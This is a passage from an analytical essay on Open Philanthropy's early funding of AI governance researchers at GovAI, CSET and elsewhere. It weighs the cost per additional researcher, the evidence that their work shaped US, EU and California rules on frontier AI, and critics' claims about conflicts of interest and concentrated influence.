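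Open Philanthropy had warned that it would have to reconsider its support if Matheny left. Dewey Murdick had replaced him by the time CSET announced more funding, and Murdick told The Hoya that the original grant had been "basically a risk". Open Philanthropy lists two more grants from 2021, of $8 million and $38.9 million, bringing its total for CSET to $101.9 million. CSET puts the last increase at $42 million. On either figure, Open Philanthropy has given CSET about six times as much as it is known to have given GovAI and its predecessors.

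| Recipient | Early direct grants | Main approach | Known results in people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI | $1.2 million before 2021, plus part of FHI's money | Young researchers, later cohorts of newcomers | 153 fellows from 2022 to 2025; alumni in governments, companies and think tanks |
| UCLA School of Law | $1.5 million in 2017 | Academic research posts | One fellow named by the school |
| CSET | $55 million in 2019 | Experienced staff helped by students | Over 50 staff and 70 student assistants; former staff in the White House and Congress |

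The same counterfactual problem applies to CSET's alumni. A former intelligence official who later works at the White House might well have ended up there without CSET. Students at Georgetown's foreign service school often choose it because they want to work in government, so many of them might well have done so anyway. CSET may have made more difference to what these people knew about AI than to where they worked.

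Some people could also be counted as results of more than one grant. Helen Toner investigated the UCLA gift for Open Philanthropy, then lived in Beijing as a GovAI research affiliate, studying AI in China. She became CSET's first director of strategy and now sits on GovAI's board. If Open Philanthropy credited her career to both GovAI and CSET, it would count her twice, and she had worked for Open Philanthropy before joining either.

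Cambridge is harder to compare because its centres do not seem to have published alumni figures like GovAI's. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's career suggests that they had some success in keeping good people. According to GovAI, on whose board he sits, he led the creation of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) from 2013 to 2015 and directed major research projects there until 2020. He now runs an AI programme at another Cambridge centre, so a count of former members in government would not include him. The ERA Fellowship also originated in Cambridge, but its alumni are not necessarily products of the university's centres.

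These cases also show the danger of judging the early bet by GovAI alone. In 2017 Open Philanthropy could not know whether Dafoe's group or the UCLA project would grow, and people now write about GovAI because it grew. The direct early grants to the two groups came to $2.7 million, more than twice the amount for GovAI. A fair assessment of funding researchers early should include the money that led to few careers.

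### What does one additional person cost?

GovAI does not publish what its fellowships cost, so the following estimate is illustrative. It assumes that 60% of the 81 fellows of 2025, about 49 people, will have longer-term jobs in AI governance a year later.

1. GovAI spent $11.9 million in 2025. Charging all of it to these people gives about $245,000 each.
2. GovAI also did research, advised governments and employed Research Scholars. Charging only 40% of its spending to the fellowships gives about $98,000 each.
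3. Some of these people would have entered the field anyway. If only a quarter would not have, GovAI added about 12 people, at about $390,000 each.

The last two assumptions matter most, and there is little evidence for either. This is the cost of each additional person under different values:

| Share of GovAI's spending charged | One in ten placements is additional | One in four | One in two | All |
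|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $490,000 | $196,000 | $98,000 | $49,000 |
| 40% | $980,000 | $390,000 | $196,000 | $98,000 |
| 100% | $2.4 million | $980,000 | $490,000 | $245,000 |

The lowest and highest figures differ by a factor of 50, but the extremes of the table are unlikely. Fellows' pay alone probably took up 11% to 14% of GovAI's spending in 2025, so attributing much less than 20% of spending to the fellowships would leave hardly anything for supervisors, managers and desks. Attributing all of it to the fellowships would treat GovAI's research as worthless. It would also be surprising if every successful fellow owed their career to GovAI. Roughly $200,000 to $1 million per additional person seems reasonable, but this range rests more on judgement than data.

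Suppose all 49 people would have entered the field without GovAI, but a year later, the average delay estimated in the alumni survey. GovAI then added 49 years of work. Counting 40% of its spending, each extra year cost about $98,000, close to a Research Scholar's salary. GovAI could therefore have got about as much extra work by hiring researchers directly. The fellowship would still be the better choice if it also made people more effective for the rest of their careers, or if a government needed them during the year they gained.

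An additional person who costs $390,000 costs about $98,000 a year if they stay in AI governance for four years and less than $20,000 a year if they stay for 20. Long-term retention may therefore matter as much as the first job, but GovAI's figure covers only the first year.

Better data could replace each assumption:

| Assumption | Data needed |
|---|---|
| The fellowship had 81 participants | An explanation of why GovAI also gives 74, which would raise every cost by about 9% |
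| 60% of them will have longer-term jobs | A follow-up of all the 2025 fellows, possible from early 2027, with the number GovAI could not trace |
| The fellowships used 40% of the budget | Spending by programme, including staff time and office space |
| A quarter of the placements are additional | The later careers of applicants who narrowly missed a place |
| An additional person stays for several years | Follow-ups after three, five and ten years |

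GovAI could collect most of this at little expense, since it already has its accounts and its database of alumni careers. To add the finalists it turned down, it would need to ask perhaps a few dozen people a year for permission to contact them again. The programme costs millions of dollars a year, so this would be a small added expense for learning whether its fellows' careers would have looked much the same without it.

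## Did the researchers change policy, and did the changes last?

GovAI probably influenced the EU's rules for advanced AI, mainly through Markus Anderljung, who helped lead the drafting of a code that shows companies how to comply. There is much less evidence that it caused the American reporting rule of October 2023 or the threshold in the EU's AI Act. Donald Trump revoked the American rule in January 2025, but state law still uses its best-known number. The British government seems to have hired more of GovAI's people than any other government, but it still had no frontier AI bill on its list of plans in September 2026.

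Each link between a piece of research and a rule can be graded by its evidence:

- **Documented:** a public record shows that rule-makers used the work or that a researcher helped write the rule.
- **Plausible:** the dates and content fit, and the researchers could reach the rule-makers, but no record shows that they made a difference.
- **Unsupported:** the dates rule the link out, or the work and the rule share only a subject.

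### Training-compute thresholds

Training compute is the total number of operations used to train an AI model. A training-compute threshold is an amount above which a model falls under a rule. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. In a year at that speed, about 10,000 chips would reach the American threshold of 10^26 operations, and about 1,000 would reach the European threshold of 10^25. Real training runs need more chips or more time, because chips rarely work at full speed.

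Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who wrote the paper at GovAI, explain why regulators like this measure. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. A developer can estimate how much it will use before training starts, and the company that rents out the chips can check the amount without learning how the model works. Compute is expensive, so a high threshold exempts universities and small firms.

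But compute is a crude measure of danger. Better algorithms get the same abilities from fewer operations, so a model below the threshold in a few years may be as capable as one above it today. Heim and Koessler therefore recommend using a threshold only as a first filter. Models above it should undergo tests, and the results should determine which safeguards they need.

Others object to the thresholds themselves. The AI researcher Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that they might quickly become obsolete. The investor Ben Horowitz asked what would happen if curing cancer took a model of that size, according to ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?*

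The American and European rules differ in more than the number:

| | US executive order, October 2023 | EU AI Act, adopted June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | 10^25 operations |
| Effect of crossing it | The company must report to the government | The law presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", which the company can dispute |
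| Main duties | Disclose training plans, security measures and the results of safety tests | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure |
| Models above it by July 2024 | None officially reported | One officially reported, and several more by outside estimates |

In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (Clark, 2024), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark says that crossing either compute threshold means, in practice, spending a lot of time dealing with government agencies. Training compute was growing about fourfold a year, so developers would take only about 20 months to go from the lower threshold to the one ten times higher.

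Heim and Koessler largely approve of how both rules use thresholds, but their paper cannot have caused either rule. It came out in May 2024, seven months after the American order and about five months after EU negotiators agreed on the main terms of the Act.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper, is a better candidate. It mentions 10^26 operations as an example of a possible threshold and suggests exempting models below it. Anderljung and his co-authors thought that training a model at that threshold would cost around $100 million or more in compute alone. A notice from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, dates the paper's release to 6 July 2023, almost four months before the order (CNAS, 2023). The link is plausible, but the paper was later revised, so the figure in current copies does not prove that the number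 came before the order. Anderljung and his co-authors also said they had no definite recommendation.

RAND has a stronger claim to have shaped the American rule. Its researchers were "a driving force" behind the new reporting requirements, according to a news item reposted as Lifeboat Foundation's *think tank tied to tech billionaires played key role* (2023). RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, had been the founding director of CSET. In 2023 he called for a licensing system that took account of compute, and Anderljung and colleagues quoted him. Heim also moved to RAND, but his May 2024 paper still listed GovAI as his affiliation, so it is unclear whether he had any part in RAND's work on the order.

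In 2023, Heim and a co-author also proposed that companies renting out computing power should verify who their largest customers are, as banks do. GovAI reported that the US government was now exploring such measures, but the official document it links to is a presidential order from January 2021, at least two years before the proposal. Although GovAI did not claim to have invented the idea, a donor could easily read its sentence as saying so.

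There is even less evidence linking GovAI to the European threshold. GovAI says its report on open-source models came up in the final negotiations over the Act, so its researchers had some access to the negotiators. But that report was about whether to let anyone download powerful models, and no public record connects GovAI to the choice of 10^25.

At least one later law also went against GovAI's advice. Heim and Koessler wanted regulators to count only the compute used in a model's main training run, because later adjustments usually added about 1% to the total and many different companies might make them. California's 2025 law on frontier AI counts the later training too, as the EU had already decided to do. Developers have since put much more compute into these later stages, so the legislators were probably right.

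### Duties on frontier AI developers

"Frontier AI Regulation" proposed requiring more of developers. It gave three reasons why ordinary rules on how people use AI might not be enough: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly during training, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse after release, and models spread quickly. For example, when Meta gave researchers access to its LLaMA model in February 2023, users posted it on several websites within a week.

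They proposed to build a system of regulation from three parts:

1. Companies, academics and consumer representatives would help develop safety standards, which could later become law.
2. Regulators would learn what developers were doing through registration, reports, audits and protection for whistleblowers.
3. A public authority would enforce the standards, with fines or, for the most dangerous models, by requiring a licence.

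The standards would include risk assessments and outside scrutiny before release, much as Shevlane and colleagues had proposed a few weeks earlier. After release, developers might repeat a short version of the risk assessment every three months.

Anderljung and his co-authors thought that licensing the models of 2023 might be excessive, and they reserved licences for activities that could cause large-scale harm and that weaker rules could not control. They worried that licences could slow useful innovation, concentrate power in a few companies or give governments a tool to abuse, and that companies might sway regulators who depended on them for expertise. Four of the 24 authors listed GovAI as an affiliation, while eight listed OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft or the research arm of the AI company Cohere. One of the eight, Sara Hooker, later criticised compute thresholds.

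People who advised legislators used the paper. GovAI's examples are Yoshua Bengio's testimony to the US Senate on 26 July 2023, less than three weeks after the release; testimony to the House that December; and the interim version of the international scientific report on AI safety. These documented citations show that witnesses and scientists found the paper useful, but not that a legislator changed a bill because of it.

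Some of its authors also claimed in Lawfare that their paper had introduced the term "frontier" AI models. But the July paper itself compares its definition of "frontier AI" with one that Shevlane and colleagues had published in May 2023, so it did not introduce the term. Because Anderljung and Leung worked on both papers, the same group can still claim to have helped spread it.

Later rules adopted much of the proposal for reporting and testing, but none of those below requires a licence:

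| Proposal | US order | California's 2025 law | EU AI Act and its code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports to government | Training plans, security and test results | Serious safety incidents | Large models and serious incidents |
| Risk assessment | Encouraged, since companies had to share any test results | Large developers must publish their approach and summaries of their assessments | Required |
| Outside testing | Not required | Companies must disclose how far they used it | Expected in many cases |
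| Licence | No | No | No |

California's law also protects whistleblowers and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and developers must register from November 2026, according to WXXI News' *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (2026). Registration was among the 2023 proposals.

The paper could plausibly have influenced the state laws, since it was well known among people who work on AI policy. But in its account of its 2025 policy work, GovAI does not claim to have helped write them.

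### Safety frameworks

In spring 2023, GovAI asked experts what companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) should do to make it safe. AGI here means AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues invited 92 people, and 51 responded (*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, 2023). Each respondent rated up to 50 statements on a scale from "strongly disagree" (−2) to "strongly agree" (2).

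On average, 85% of respondents agreed with a statement and fewer than 5% disagreed. Agreement reached 98% for seven practices, including risk assessments before release, tests for dangerous capabilities and outside audits of models. GovAI shared the results widely with policymakers in the EU and Britain.

The agreement is less impressive than it sounds. The researchers chose whom to invite, and they acknowledge that they probably favoured people they knew. About half of the respondents worked for AI companies. People who disliked the idea may have been less likely to answer, and few experts from fields such as aviation safety took part. The statements were also abstract. Almost anyone can agree that a company should assess risks before releasing a model, but it's harder to agree on who should assess them and which results should stop the release.

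Respondents were less enthusiastic about the kind of rule the US government adopted a few months later. Requiring companies to register large training runs with a government scored 1.1, compared with 1.9 for risk assessments before release. Telling a government before releasing a model scored 0.9 overall and 0.5 among company staff, although the differences between groups were not statistically significant. If the White House had followed the survey, it would probably have started with testing rather than reports about training.

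Schuett and colleagues describe four steps by which a practice can become law. Companies try out different methods, some become best practice, standards bodies write them down, and legislators make them compulsory. Safety frameworks have come close to following this path. Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs in 2023, before any government required them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks, to define intolerable levels of risk, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risk below those levels.

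GovAI plausibly contributed to the Seoul commitments. It had sent its survey to British officials and had people seconded to Britain's technology department in 2024, when Britain co-hosted the summit. But three leading companies had written frameworks before the summit, and GovAI describes its role mainly as helping to improve and assess frameworks afterward. The group that became METR was also working on a standard for dangerous capability tests when GovAI ran its survey.

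The clearest case is the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Anderljung, a GovAI researcher, was a vice-chair of the group that drafted the part on systemic risk. The AI Act states developers' duties in broad terms, and the Code, which is now in use, explains how to fulfil them. Companies do not have to sign the Code, but signing gives them an easier way to show that they comply with the Act.

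Two features of the Code also resemble earlier GovAI work. Heim and Koessler had argued a year before that the codes should make safeguards depend on test results, not just on compute. The Code asks companies to define risk levels by what a model can do and to plan safeguards for each level. In 2023 the survey team, which included Anderljung, had noted that AI companies did not seem to have board risk committees, chief risk officers or internal audit teams. The Code gives these as examples of who could be responsible for managing risk.

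Anderljung plausibly introduced or defended these ideas, but no public record shows who proposed each passage. He was one of more than a dozen chairs and vice-chairs, and companies, academics and campaign groups commented on several drafts. Banks have long had risk committees and auditors, so anyone familiar with financial regulation might have suggested these ideas.

### What survived

The American order, which Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023, was the shortest-lived. Trump revoked it on returning to office, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024), a paper from the Institute for Law & AI that Heim co-wrote. The practical loss was probably small, and the order mattered more as a precedent. When it came out, Understanding AI's *Joe Biden's ambitious plan to regulate AI, explained* predicted little short-term effect. No released model seemed to have crossed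 the threshold, and the companies most likely to cross it had already promised to test their models.

California took up that precedent. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator, introduced SB 1047, which also used the 10^26 threshold. The legislature passed the bill, but the governor vetoed it. Wiener then wrote a milder bill with the same threshold, which became law in 2025. It requires companies to publish their safety frameworks.

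The threshold's future is less certain. Carnegie Endowment (2025) compared rules that apply to models, such as SB 1047, with rules that apply to uses of AI, and asked how to structure a better system. California's law already imposes some duties only on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A training threshold does not measure the compute used to run models, and GovAI researchers have studied how AI policy might need to change as companies use more compute for this rather than for training.

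The federal government took up AI policy again in 2026. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that the White House issued an order on AI innovation and security at the start of June, and that OpenAI published its own plan for federal rules the next day. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had also drafted a bipartisan bill. None of this revived Biden's order, and no public record shows that GovAI's people shaped any of it.

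Britain had no frontier AI law, and the government's *Artificial intelligence update* of September 2026 listed no bill to create one. GovAI researchers had proposed a flexible regulator for advanced AI in a 2025 report on British policy. They had set out the general approach in *From Principles to Rules* (2024), which recommends that regulators begin mostly with broad principles and make the requirements more specific as they learn. UK AISI did last. The international standards that Downing Street promised in November were for discussion with other countries and would not by themselves bind a British developer.

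The EU's rules have lasted best. The duties on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. By December 2026 the Commission had held those powers for only a few months, so there had been little time to test the rules in practice.

### Did people outlast the policies?

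Part of the case for funding people is that they can keep working after a policy fails. The fairest test would be to follow the people who worked on an abandoned rule and see whether they shaped its replacement. But no public record names a GovAI researcher among the drafters of Biden's order, so the test has to include people who worked on the ideas behind it:

| Person | Earlier work | What they did next | Part in a later rule |
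|---|---|---|---|
| Markus Anderljung | Led the 2023 paper on frontier regulation | Stayed at GovAI and helped lead the EU Code | Documented |
| Jonas Schuett (now Freund) | Led the 2023 survey and co-wrote the paper | Stayed at GovAI and now studies how companies can comply | Plausible |
| Lennart Heim | Studied compute thresholds | Joined RAND and co-wrote a legal paper on thresholds | Plausible |
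| Jade Leung | Co-wrote the 2023 paper while at OpenAI | Joined UK AISI | No British law to shape |
| Fellows at the US Department of Commerce | Arrived in 2024 | Unknown | Unsupported |

Anderljung's career is good evidence for the claim. The 2023 paper was mainly about the United States, and when American policy changed, he could take what he had learned to Brussels, whereas a law cannot be moved to another jurisdiction. But he was already a senior researcher, so his case, like Leung's, is little evidence of the fellowship's value.

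California's experience is less favourable to the bet on people. Wiener, a politician, put the American threshold into a lasting law after one failed attempt. Published rules can outlast the governments that made them and the jobs of the people who advised on them, so he could copy the number from a revoked order without hiring anyone who had worked on it.

The two routes can also work together. A legislator can copy a threshold from an old rule, but someone still has to decide whether it suits newer models and what should happen when a model exceeds it. In 2025, GovAI researchers forecast how many models would exceed various thresholds by 2028, which is the sort of help a regulator might need. It is unclear whether any regulator has used the forecast.

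### ChatGPT, companies and politicians

Much of this would probably have happened without GovAI. Within months of ChatGPT's release in late 2022, politicians faced questions about AI that were hard to ignore. The White House met the heads of Alphabet, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI in May 2023, and Biden met AI researchers in June. In July seven companies agreed to voluntary commitments (*White House Moves to Regulate AI*). "Frontier AI Regulation" came out that same month, so work on the commitments must have begun before the paper was public.

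Many Americans also supported regulation. Anderljung and colleagues cite a January 2022 poll in which 52% supported having a regulator approve certain AI systems in advance, and an April 2023 poll in which 70% did. The two polls may not be comparable, but the first shows that the idea had majority support before ChatGPT was released.

Other experts were giving similar advice. Two weeks after the paper's release, the think tank CNAS sent the White House its *Response to OSTP "National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence Request for Information"* (2023), which urged measures for frontier AI, from safety research to risk assessments around a model's release. CNAS's advice was not wholly separate from GovAI's work, because Anderljung and another of the paper's authors also had posts at CNAS. Still, with RAND and CNAS both involved, the White House would have heard much of the same advice if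 GovAI had closed in 2022. In China, an early draft of an AI law also used training compute as one sign that a system needed stricter rules.

Companies had their own reasons to accept these policies. A reporting threshold that no existing model had reached placed little burden on them, and the Seoul commitments let each company write its own framework. Lobbying may help explain why no government adopted licences, though Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the Senate in May 2023 that he supported licensing the most powerful models. Governments' views on growth and competition with China probably mattered too, perhaps most when Trump revoked the order.

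These explanations account well for why governments acted in 2023, but less well for the details of what they wrote. Even when the public is alarmed, someone has to define systemic risk and decide how to divide duties between a company's board and its auditors, often to a short deadline.

GovAI's effect on the Code therefore depends on who would have taken Anderljung's place. The AI Act called for a code, and the Commission would have found another vice-chair. The text might be nearly the same if that person had known as much about how AI companies manage risk. If the Commission would instead have chosen a lawyer new to the subject, or someone with closer ties to the companies, GovAI's early donors may have helped improve the rules, though they did not know in 2017 that Europe would write them.

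## Did one funder and one network gain too much influence?

Critics of the early grants say that a small set of people, many of them connected to effective altruism, took money from one main funder, trained together, and then advised or joined the bodies that regulate AI. Most of that is accurate. There is much less evidence for some critics' further claims that the network steers its members' advice or has turned the public against AI. It is also unclear whether its members all think alike, which is the most important question for a bet on people.

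In *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, Roytburg (2025) traces effective altruism, a movement to do the most good with money and careers, to the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord. Some of its members are longtermists, who prioritize preventing disasters that could ruin humanity's future, including pandemics, nuclear war and AI that escapes human control. Ord was on GovAI's advisory board, so the movement was linked to GovAI at a senior level.

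### What reporters found in 2023

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarises where they worked. The three senators leading on AI legislation for the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, each had a fellow. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Others worked at the departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security, or with two congressional committees helping to develop AI rules. A 1970 law allows non-profits to pay for such fellows.

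Critics quoted by Politico inferred that the fellows were drawing Congress towards long-term risks and away from rules that would restrict technology companies sooner. Lazzaro also described the influence as covert. A list of salaries cannot prove either claim, and Lazzaro gives no example of a bill that a fellow changed. "Covert" is too strong because Open Philanthropy keeps a public database of its grants, though few people meeting a senator's adviser would think to check it.

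The fellows in the investigation were probably from the Horizon Institute, which Open Philanthropy helped create, rather than from GovAI. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that Horizon placed people in the same kinds of offices that year. The investigation is therefore better evidence of Open Philanthropy's reach than of GovAI's.

*Cronyism AI Summit Edition* (2023), by the journalistic non-profit The Citizens, lists grants of about $2.3 million from effective altruist funders to David Krueger, a researcher on the taskforce that became UK AISI. Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023) reports that he "personally received" the money, but grants of that size to an academic usually pay for research and staff.

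The Citizens also described the ties of another member, Paul Christiano. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI, where Christiano worked. He was a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy at the time and lived with its executive director, Holden Karnofsky. Karnofsky later advised Christiano's own research centre, which became one of the taskforce's partners. For the 2017 tie, The Citizens linked to the disclosure section of Open Philanthropy's own grant page, which let reporters find the conflict but did not remove it.

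The Citizens concluded from these ties that big technology companies and effective altruism together explained the British summit's focus on distant catastrophes. It made much of its case through questions. For example, it asked how Christiano's links had helped him without showing that they had. The other two people it examined had ties mainly to Google. Matt Clifford's investment company had taken money from DeepMind's founders, and Yoshua Bengio's institute had received $10 million from Google. None of the four was from GovAI.

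The technology department said that its normal conflict-of-interest policy and its rules on jobs people take afterwards would cover all taskforce appointments. It did not reply when The Citizens asked what this meant in practice. That is a fair ground for complaint, because outsiders cannot tell whether a policy works without knowing how officials apply it.

### Complaints from opposite sides

AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies how automated systems affect people now, objects to the balance of funding. Its *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) accepts that long-term risks deserve attention, but argues that longtermism and effective altruism receive "outsized resources" because they suit Silicon Valley's ambitions and ideology. The group's *AI Safety Summit* adds that catastrophe makes an appealing story for journalists and that, on the most cynical reading, warnings about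 it help companies protect their market power and shape regulation for their own benefit.

The point about money is hard to dispute. Open Philanthropy is known to have given well over $100 million to GovAI and CSET alone. The cynical reading fits GovAI less well, because its researchers have proposed enforcement powers and licences. They have also studied some present-day questions. Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek wrote a 2023 paper on whether a few companies will dominate the market for large AI models, and GovAI hired its first staff researcher on automation and jobs that year.

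Opponents of regulation have made nearly the opposite complaint. The Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published a letter in which Ted Cruz, then its senior Republican, asked the attorney general to investigate whether GovAI should have registered as a foreign agent. American law requires people and groups to register if they engage in political activities in the United States on behalf of a foreign principal, such as a government or organisation abroad.

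Cruz had good evidence that GovAI tried to influence policy. GovAI had answered federal requests for comment, and its staff had met policymakers in Washington, which he called lobbying. A draft federal guide on preventing the misuse of AI cited GovAI several times. Cruz also argued that the exemption for academic work did not apply, because it covers only people who do nothing but academic work.

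He had much less evidence of foreign control. He noted that GovAI's leaders were based in Britain and that it was running a conference with UK AISI, but he named no foreign government that paid GovAI or gave it orders. GovAI's largest funder was American. He called its American branch a mere shell subsidiary, but GovAI says the American charity controls the British company. He also counted an appearance at a Senate forum against GovAI, but the speaker was Korinek, a professor at the University of Virginia.

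GovAI replied that it would cooperate with the authorities if required and called itself a "strictly independent organisation", according to *US senator Ted Cruz demands probe into European influence* (2024), a Reuters report in Business Day. Cruz's letter was a request for an investigation, so it does not show that GovAI broke the law.

In November 2025 David Sacks, Donald Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, alleged that a $1 billion campaign by a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist billionaires had caused public distrust of AI. Roytburg explains that Sacks relied on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has mapped hundreds of groups concerned with existential risk from AI. Weiss-Blatt traces much of their money to a few donors, chiefly Dustin Moskovitz, who gave through Open Philanthropy, and calls the movement "top down".

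Weiss-Blatt's map is useful evidence that funding is concentrated, but Sacks drew too much from it. He cited a poll in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. Many differences between the two countries could explain that gap. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, pointed out to Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not the donors' main concerns. He also noted that groups on the map may use similar language without coordinating. An Open Philanthropy spokesperson replied that the organization supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on AI's risks and sees enormous potential benefits in the technology.

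Open Philanthropy's known grants to GovAI and its predecessors would be less than 2% of the billion dollars in Sacks's account, so GovAI is at most a small part of what he described.

These critics cannot all be right about the direction of the influence. The 2023 critics thought the network was protecting companies from regulation, while Sacks thinks it is turning the public against AI. AlgorithmWatch wants more attention to present-day harms, but Cruz treated GovAI's interest in unemployment and inequality as a sign of "left-wing social policy". They all object to a few donors having so much say, and that objection is stronger than any of their accounts of what the donors want.

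### The ties that are on record

Several people have connected GovAI to its donors or to other organisations that those donors fund:

| Person | Role at GovAI | Other role |
|---|---|---|
| Ajeya Cotra | Advisory board until 2024 | Senior Program Officer at Open Philanthropy in May 2024 |
| Helen Toner | Advisory board, now a director | Investigated a grant for Open Philanthropy in 2017; now interim head of CSET |
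| Michael Aird | Affiliate | AI Program Director at Longview Philanthropy |

Cotra had the most direct conflict of interest. She served for about three years, during which Open Philanthropy made its first large grants to the independent GovAI. Her title comes from GovAI's May 2024 report, and she may have held a different post when she joined in 2021. GovAI was then about to secure its two-year commitment from Open Philanthropy.

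It is not clear whether Cotra had any part in that decision. Funders sometimes put an employee on a grantee's board to monitor how their money is used, and a well-informed adviser can help both sides. But someone who has helped plan an organisation's growth may find it hard to recommend spending less on it.

Two safeguards limited the problem at GovAI. The advisory board could only make recommendations, and under GovAI's conflict-of-interest rules Cotra should have stayed out of decisions about her employer, Open Philanthropy. Those rules did not apply inside Open Philanthropy, where staff and donors made the funding decisions.

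Toner's case is less troubling than it looks in a list. The gift she investigated, according to Open Philanthropy's *UCLA School of Law*, went to a different university, and she became a GovAI affiliate only after leaving Open Philanthropy. Her present position matters more. She runs CSET, which Open Philanthropy has funded since the center launched, and helps oversee GovAI, another grantee. She may be slower than an outsider to question a funder that both depend on. If GovAI and CSET ever compete for the same grant, she should take no part in GovAI's decision.

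The board has become somewhat more independent. In late November 2026 GovAI listed four directors. None worked for Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), and two were academics. Ord was no longer listed, though he may still be on the board of the British subsidiary.

### Do GovAI's people agree with one another?

Nobody seems to have surveyed the alumni about their policy views, so the best evidence is what they publish and where they work. This evidence suggests that they agree that advanced AI is important, differ somewhat on what to do about it, and seldom argue with each other in public.

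GovAI's best-known work on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, is a 2023 report arguing that some future models may be too dangerous to release. Of its 22 authors, one now runs Longview's AI programme, another directs LawAI, and a third sits on GovAI's board. Judging by their titles, none of the more than 60 outputs GovAI lists from January 2023 to March 2024 makes the opposite case. The AI Now Institute and the Foundation for American Innovation, which have hired GovAI fellows, may well take other views, but the opinions of the fellows they hired are not documented.

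Export controls show a similar pattern. Lennart Heim co-wrote an article on how Chinese firms evade American chip controls and advice on closing one possible loophole, the renting of restricted chips through the cloud. Both are about making the controls work. But people GovAI didn't train support the controls too. According to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, national security hawks and effective altruists both tend to favour them. Jeffrey Ding studies how countries adopt technology, so he might put less weight on denying China the best chips, but sharing a board with Heim is not evidence of what he thinks about Heim's work.

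Views on licensing have varied more, though mostly within the work of the same people. Markus Anderljung led the 2023 paper that presented licences as an option and described their dangers. A year later he and Heim co-wrote the paper on how society could adapt to advanced AI. They and their co-authors argued that controlling which systems companies build becomes less feasible as more developers enter the field, and that such controls also hamper good uses. They seem to be testing their own proposals, which is healthy, but that is different from having a colleague who thinks the proposals are wrong.

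In 2023, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed that developers coordinate pauses in response to safety test results. The 2024 fellows' later employers included Google DeepMind, which builds the most capable models it can, and the Future of Life Institute, which had organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause. People in those two jobs presumably disagree about how fast AI should advance, though an employer's position is only a rough guide to an employee's.

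The trainees' backgrounds vary more than their publications do. GovAI's nine Research Scholars in May 2024 included a political philosopher, a former clerk at Canada's Supreme Court, former government staff from three countries, and two people with technical training. GovAI's affiliates in late 2026 include the head of a Finnish foreign policy institute and the founder of Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation.

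But at least three of those nine scholars had already worked at organisations close to effective altruism or longtermism. Two came from the Center on Long-Term Risk, and a third had been at the Forethought Foundation and Founders Pledge. All nine had European or North American degrees or employers. GovAI does not publish figures on its fellows' countries, disciplines or politics, so it is hard to say whether the scholars are typical. Readers also cannot check its promise of a bipartisan cohort in Washington without some account of who attended.

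### How a shared mistake grows

A shared mistake does more harm as the group of advisers grows, as this example with invented numbers shows.

Suppose a government follows the majority of its advisers, each of whom is right 70% of the time. In one version, the advisers judge independently. In the other, they all learned the same assumption, which has an 80% chance of being true. Each adviser is right 80% of the time if the assumption is true and 30% of the time if it is false. The average is still 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 30% = 70%, so a single adviser looks equally good in both versions.

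| Number of advisers | Majority right, independent advisers | Majority right, shared assumption | Majority right if that assumption is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 30% |
| 3 | 78% | 76% | 22% |
| 11 | 92% | 81% | 8% |
| 101 | Over 99.9% | 80% | Almost never |

A larger group of advisers is much more reliable if they judge independently, but going from 11 advisers to 101 brings no improvement if they share an assumption. If that assumption is false, each additional adviser makes the government more likely to choose badly, because the few who happen to be right lose the vote by a wider margin. A funder who sees only 101 successful placements would have no way to notice this problem.

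Governments hear from many people outside this network. GovAI's known alumni are a small minority even at UK AISI. The EU and California also overruled a GovAI recommendation, and probably improved on it, when they decided to count computing power used after a model's main training run. The danger of too much influence is greater in a small drafting group, where two or three people may know the subject well and the rest rely on them. It also extends beyond GovAI, because one funder supports several organisations that train people and hire from each other.

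### Attempts to widen the money and the intake

GovAI has acknowledged its dependence on a few donors. In May 2024 it called Open Philanthropy its "largest funder to date" and expected to hire a full-time fundraiser that year to find other funders. A year later, it expected to make that hire in 2025. In late November 2026, no job title on its staff list mentioned fundraising, though the Head of Community and Partnerships may do some of this work.

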